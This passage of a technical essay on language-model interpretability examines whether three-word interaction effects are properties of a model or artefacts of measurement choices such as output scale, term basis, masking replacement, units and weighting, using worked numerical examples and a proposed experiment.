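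An even simpler check would be to delete the Fourier coefficients that ProxySPEX produces for groups of more than two words and see how far R² falls. This would need no new runs of the language model. For attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer, the same study split the sum of the squared coefficients into parts from single heads, interactions within layers and interactions between layers. A similar split for words, by group size, would show how much of ProxySPEX's advantage comes from pairs, though it would inherit any mistakes of the decision trees.

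### Larger models

All the figures for each interaction order come from DistilBERT and a Llama model with about three billion parameters, both far smaller than the leading models of 2026. A larger model might depend more on large groups of words because it can learn subtler patterns, or less because it works better when words are missing. We can't infer either from the small models' figures.

The ProxySPEX results do not clearly extend the range of model sizes. In the main text, Butler and colleagues name eight-billion-parameter Llama models for the two question-answering tasks, but in the appendix they report using the three-billion-parameter model for both.

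In their 2026 summary of this work, Butler and colleagues give no new R² figures by order. They write that SPEX matches existing interaction methods on short inputs and keeps that performance as texts grow to thousands of words. The claim about short inputs fits the results for reviews, but the claim about longer texts is too generous. SPEX's R² on reviews fell from 1.00 for the shortest to 0.71 for the longest, though it stayed ahead of single-word methods.

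Thies and colleagues (2026) also use DistilBERT on film reviews for their language tests. They measure how close the estimated interaction scores come to the exact ones, and do not report R² by order for a language model. A method that calculated every pair score perfectly would have zero error on their measure even if pairs explained only half of the model's behaviour.

Thies and colleagues report R² for pairwise explanations of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but they divide the squared error by the sum of the squared outputs. Kang and colleagues divide it by the variation of the outputs around their average. If a model's outputs average 10 and typically vary by 1, a surrogate that always predicts 10 gets an R² of 0 by Kang's formula and 0.99 by Thies's. A high score on CLIP therefore cannot be compared with the 0.53 for DROP or the 0.90 for reviews.

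## Whether the order of an effect depends on how it is measured

The order of an effect can depend on how it is measured, just as two formulas for R² can give the same surrogate very different scores. Testing whether a model has a three-word effect requires choosing an output scale, a set of terms, a replacement for masked words and the units. Measuring the size of the effect also requires choosing how to weight the masked versions. Changing one of these choices at a time shows which can create or remove a three-word effect.

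### Output scale

Suppose a classifier's log-odds for "positive" are −3 when three words are masked, and rise by 2 for each one left unmasked. The words' effects add up, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. The table shows the same outputs on two other scales.

| | Log-odds | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No words remain | −3 | −3.05 | 0.047 |
| One word | −1 | −1.31 | 0.269 |
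| Two words | 1 | −0.31 | 0.731 |
| Three words | 3 | −0.05 | 0.953 |
| Möbius coefficient of each word | 2 | 1.74 | 0.22 |
| Möbius coefficient of each pair | 0 | −0.74 | 0.24 |
| Möbius coefficient of the triple | 0 | 0 | −0.48 |

On the probability scale, each pair has a coefficient of 0.731 − 2(0.269) + 0.047 = 0.24, and the triple has 0.953 − 3(0.731) + 3(0.269) − 0.047 = −0.48. So the highest order is one, two or three, depending on the scale. The interactions come from the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities, which is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1. (The triple is exactly zero on the log-probability scale only because these log-odds are symmetrical around zero.)

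The triple's Möbius coefficient on the probability scale is twice the size of a pair's, but the triple accounts for only 4% of the variance under random masking. The pairs' Fourier coefficients are zero, so a surrogate that uses only single words has an R² of 0.96.

Measuring an effect in log-odds does not always remove interactions. If each word instead added 0.3 to a starting probability of 0.05, the words would not interact in probability, but in log-odds they would have interaction coefficients of −1.09 for each pair and 2.17 for the triple.

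Log-odds are the better scale for studying how a model combines evidence, because a network adds up raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. Probability is better for questions about consequences, such as how often a model will give a harmful answer if someone deletes a word. Qin and colleagues use log-odds, as do Ren and colleagues. Kang and colleagues use log-probability for written answers, which may create some of the interactions they find in question answering.

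When a model chooses among many tokens, even log-odds can contain interactions when each word adds a fixed amount to every raw score. Log-odds compare the correct answer with all the others combined, and combining the others involves adding exponentials of their raw scores, which introduces some curvature. The trolley experiment avoided this by subtracting the log-probability of "False" from that of "True", which leaves only the difference between two raw scores.

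Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the outputs in the same order. In the invented "never fails" example, "never" lowers the score when "fails" is masked and raises it when "fails" is present. Such a change of scale cannot reverse either effect, so the two words still interact.

A similar test works for triples. A triple's coefficient adds four outputs (for the version with all three words and the three versions with one word) and subtracts four others (for the three versions with two words and the version with none). If both sets are sorted from highest to lowest, the coefficient is positive on every increasing scale when each added output is at least as high as the subtracted output in the same position and at least one is higher.

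The "break a leg" classifier passes this ranking test because its positive outputs are 1, 0, 0, 0 and its negative outputs are all 0. The log-odds example fails. Its highest positive output (0.953) is above its highest negative output (0.731), but its second-highest positive output (0.269) is below its second-highest negative output (also 0.731).

### AND terms and OR terms

Now suppose the output is 1 if at least one of three words remains and 0 if all three are masked. In AND terms, each word has a coefficient of +1, each pair −1 and the triple +1. The pair coefficients are negative to correct for double counting, since a second word adds nothing to the first. The same rule can be written as a single OR term with a coefficient of 1.

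With ten interchangeable words, the AND description needs 1,023 terms. Qin and colleagues show that swapping the roles of masked and unmasked words turns an OR interaction into an AND interaction with the opposite sign. In the three-word example, the output drops by 1 only when all three words are missing.

The choice of terms affects how a reader would describe the rule. A reader might infer three conflicts between pairs of words from the AND terms, but would see from the OR term that the words are substitutes. Switching to OR terms cannot make the effect pairwise, though, because the OR term involves three words. Any function that can be written with AND terms for single words and pairs can also be written with OR terms for single words and pairs, and vice versa. The same holds for Fourier terms. Whether an exact description needs a triple therefore does not depend on which of these sets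 of terms a researcher uses.

### What replaces a masked word

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes five ways to remove a word:

- replace it with a special mask token;
- replace its internal numbers with zeros;
- delete it, which shortens the text;
- block attention to it, which leaves the positions of the other words unchanged;
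- sample likely replacements from another language model and average the results.

Sampling was more than ten times slower than the other methods.

How words are removed can change the order of an effect, even in one attention step. In the earlier dilution example, deleting words gave outputs of 0, 6, 8 and 9 for none to three remaining words, and the three-word interaction had a coefficient of 3. If placeholders with a content of 0 replace the missing words instead, the outputs are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no interaction. Blocking attention to the missing words gives the same result as deletion here if the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

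Replacing masked words with samples from a language model can make a three-word effect look like a two-word effect. If the "a" in "break a leg" is masked, the model will almost always restore it, so the classifier still outputs 1. If the model rarely restores "break" or "leg", the effect appears to depend on those two words alone, with a coefficient of about 1 for the pair and about 0 for the triple.

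Jumelet and Zuidema describe a disagreement among researchers about whether the replacement for a removed word should fit the remaining words. A replacement that fits keeps the text close to what the model saw in training. But it also preserves the removed word's connection with the others, and opponents argue that removing a word should break that connection.

### Interactions created by unnatural text

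A model may behave erratically on text unlike anything in its training data, so placeholders can create interactions that have little to do with the original sentence.

Qin and colleagues had to choose a placeholder for each of their 50 models. They used an unknown-word token for Llama 2, a padding token for Llama 3, an end-of-text token for many Qwen models, and an image-padding token for two sizes of Qwen3. They argue that these replacements remove the words' meaning without introducing artefacts. That seems doubtful for the end-of-text token, since a model may have learned that text before it is irrelevant to text after it.

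Suppose a classifier gives a review 1 point for "brilliant" and nothing for two later words, but ignores everything before an end-of-text marker. Replacing either later word with that marker also removes the effect of "brilliant". The output is 1 only when all three words remain, so masking this way yields a three-word effect. Deleting the words instead would show that "brilliant" acts alone.

The choice of placeholder token could also affect comparisons between models. In fine-tuned Qwen3 models, the researchers' score for sensitivity to small prompt changes falls from 1.67 for the smallest model to 1.41 for the largest, but rises from 1.48 to 1.50 between the models with four and eight billion parameters. The placeholder also changes between these two models. This may be a coincidence, and running both models with the same token would show whether it is.

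Placeholders can also hide large effects by removing words only partially. According to *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), if the value that stands for a missing input is wrong for m of the inputs in a group, a single effect of the whole group shows up as 2^m effects of different sizes. In the paper's experiments, wrong values usually produced more low-order effects and fewer high-order ones.

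Suppose the "break a leg" classifier multiplies the strengths of its three words, and each word has a strength of 1 when present. If masked words are replaced by a perfect placeholder, with a strength of 0, the triple has a coefficient of 1 and all other coefficients are 0. A weak placeholder with a strength of 0.5 gives outputs of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 when zero, one, two and three words are present. The constant, the three words, the three pairs and the triple then each have a coefficient of 1/8. Under random masking, the R² of the best pairwise surrogate is 0.86 with the perfect placeholder and 0.996 with the weak one, even though the classifier is the same. A pairwise explanation can therefore look excellent because the masking was too weak.

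Published comparisons of replacements mostly concern pairs. On Jumelet and Zuidema's bracket language, three methods scored between 0.96 and 0.99 with fitting replacements, but only 0.82 to 0.88 with independently drawn symbols. The choice of replacement therefore affects which pairs rank highest, but these scores do not measure how often it creates or removes a triple.

One response is to average over several replacements, as *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) does for deletion, blocked attention and a mask token. Averaging makes the results depend less on any one method, but it can hide disagreement. If a triple has a coefficient of 3 under deletion and 0 under the other two methods, the average is 1, which matches none of the three.

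### Words and phrases as units

Treating "never fails" as one unit turns the pair effect between the two words into a single-unit effect. It also turns any three-way effect among "never", "fails" and a third word into a pair effect. Merging words lowers the order of every effect that involves more than one of them.

Merging also adds effects together. In the "never fails" example, the new unit has a score of −1 − 2 + 5 = 2. Suppose "impress" has interactions of −1 with "never" and −1 with "fails", and the triple has a coefficient of 2. The interaction between "never fails" and "impress" is then −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. A researcher who used the phrase as a unit would conclude that it does not interact with "impress", although each of its words does.

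Qin and colleagues group words into larger units in long instructions to save computation. In a question about which characters from *The X-Files* are bald, they treat "bald or balding" and "Walter Skinner" as single units, so an interaction between them involves five words but has an order of two. They report that their main conclusions stayed the same with these units, but those conclusions are about how stable interactions are, so they do not establish how many words the effects need.

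They also label order relative to the length of the input, calling an interaction low-order if it includes at most a third of the units. In the 13-word question about animals that lay eggs, groups of up to four words count as low-order, including "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs". The finding that low-order interactions are more stable is therefore not evidence that pairs are more stable than triples.

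### Which masked versions count

When every masked version of a 20-word sentence has equal weight, a random version is missing ten words on average. If each word instead had a 90% chance of staying, a random version would be missing only two words on average, and most versions would resemble the original.

For "break a leg", let p be the chance that each word stays. The best pairwise surrogate has a constant of p³, a score of −p² for each word and p for each pair. The table shows how this fit changes with p.

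| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.125 | 0.729 |
| Score of each word | −0.25 | −0.81 |
| Score of each pair | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Prediction for all three words (true value 1) | 0.875 | 0.999 |
| Prediction with one word missing (true value 0) | 0.125 | 0.009 |
| Prediction with all three missing (true value 0) | 0.125 | 0.729 |
| R² under the same weighting | 0.86 | 0.996 |

The second surrogate is almost perfect near the full sentence and useless when the whole idiom is missing. The triple's Möbius coefficient is 1 in both cases because it does not depend on the weighting. The weighting does change how much accuracy an explanation loses by leaving the triple out.

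Pairs can explain a smaller share of the variance when versions stay close to the full sentence. For the rule that any one of three words is enough, R² falls from 0.86 to 0.27 when p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. At p = 0.9 the output is 1 in 99.9% of versions, so there is little variance to explain, and the predictions are very accurate despite the low R², with a typical error of only about 0.03.

### Convention or property of the model

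One could conclude from these examples that the order of an effect is a convention. A model turns texts into outputs, and researchers choose which altered texts to compare and on what scale. In the log-odds example, all three columns correctly describe the same classifier. If researchers treated a whole sentence as a single unit, every effect in it would be first-order. On this view, saying that "the model has a third-order effect" is incomplete unless researchers also state the units, comparisons and scale they used.

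One can reply that an effect is a property of the model if it appears under every reasonable choice of measurement. Many properties depend on how they are measured in some cases but not in others. Choosing between AND, OR and Fourier terms cannot remove the need for a triple. Weighting changes the triple's importance but not its coefficient, and the ranking test identifies triples that do not depend on the scale. If the question is about words, the units are already fixed, so the main dispute is about replacements.

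Sparsity is one possible guide to the right replacement. In the experiments in *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values*, the correct values gave few effects, mostly of high order. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that used sparsity to choose the values. This would work for "break a leg", where the perfect placeholder leaves one coefficient and the weak one leaves eight. But the sparsest replacement isn't always the best, because a placeholder that made the model give the same output every time would leave no interactions. And if replacements are chosen for their sparsity, the resulting sparsity can no longer be used as evidence about the model.

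An experiment could settle the question for a particular sentence. For "Her acting never fails to impress", the experiment would replace "never" with "often", "fails" with "manages" and "impress" with "disappoint", in every combination. All eight versions, including the original, are grammatical, although one or two are unusual.

| Version | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | praise |
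| Her acting never manages to disappoint | praise |
| Her acting often fails to disappoint | praise |
| Her acting often manages to impress | praise |
| Her acting never fails to disappoint | criticism |
| Her acting never manages to impress | criticism |
| Her acting often fails to impress | criticism |
| Her acting often manages to disappoint | criticism |

Each replacement reverses the meaning, so the sentences follow the parity rule for three words. The four sentences that express praise are the ones that count positively in the triple's coefficient. A classifier that scores all of them above the four that express criticism passes the ranking test, and no pairwise surrogate can reproduce its outputs under any increasing rescaling.

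This result alone would not satisfy someone who thinks order is a convention, because "disappoint" is the opposite of "impress", not its absence. The researchers should therefore repeat the test by replacing the word with a mask or padding token, an unknown-word token and sampled words, by deleting it, and by blocking attention to it. Both sides should agree on the list of methods before seeing any results, so that no one can drop an inconvenient method later.

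They should also run the placeholder and deletion tests on "Her", "acting" and "to", three words with no obvious joint effect. If these words have a triple coefficient of similar size, the masking is probably responsible. Rounding should matter little for any triple, because its coefficient combines only eight rounding errors and each is small. Qin and colleagues ran their models at 16-bit precision, which stores a score near 10 to the nearest 0.008.

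If "never", "fails" and "impress" pass the ranking test in the same direction with every replacement, and the control words show much smaller effects, we can reasonably say that the model has a three-word effect in this sentence. If the effect appears with "disappoint" as a replacement but vanishes with a padding token, the supporters of convention are right that the order depends on how it is measured in this sentence, and anyone who reports the order must also report what replaced the words.
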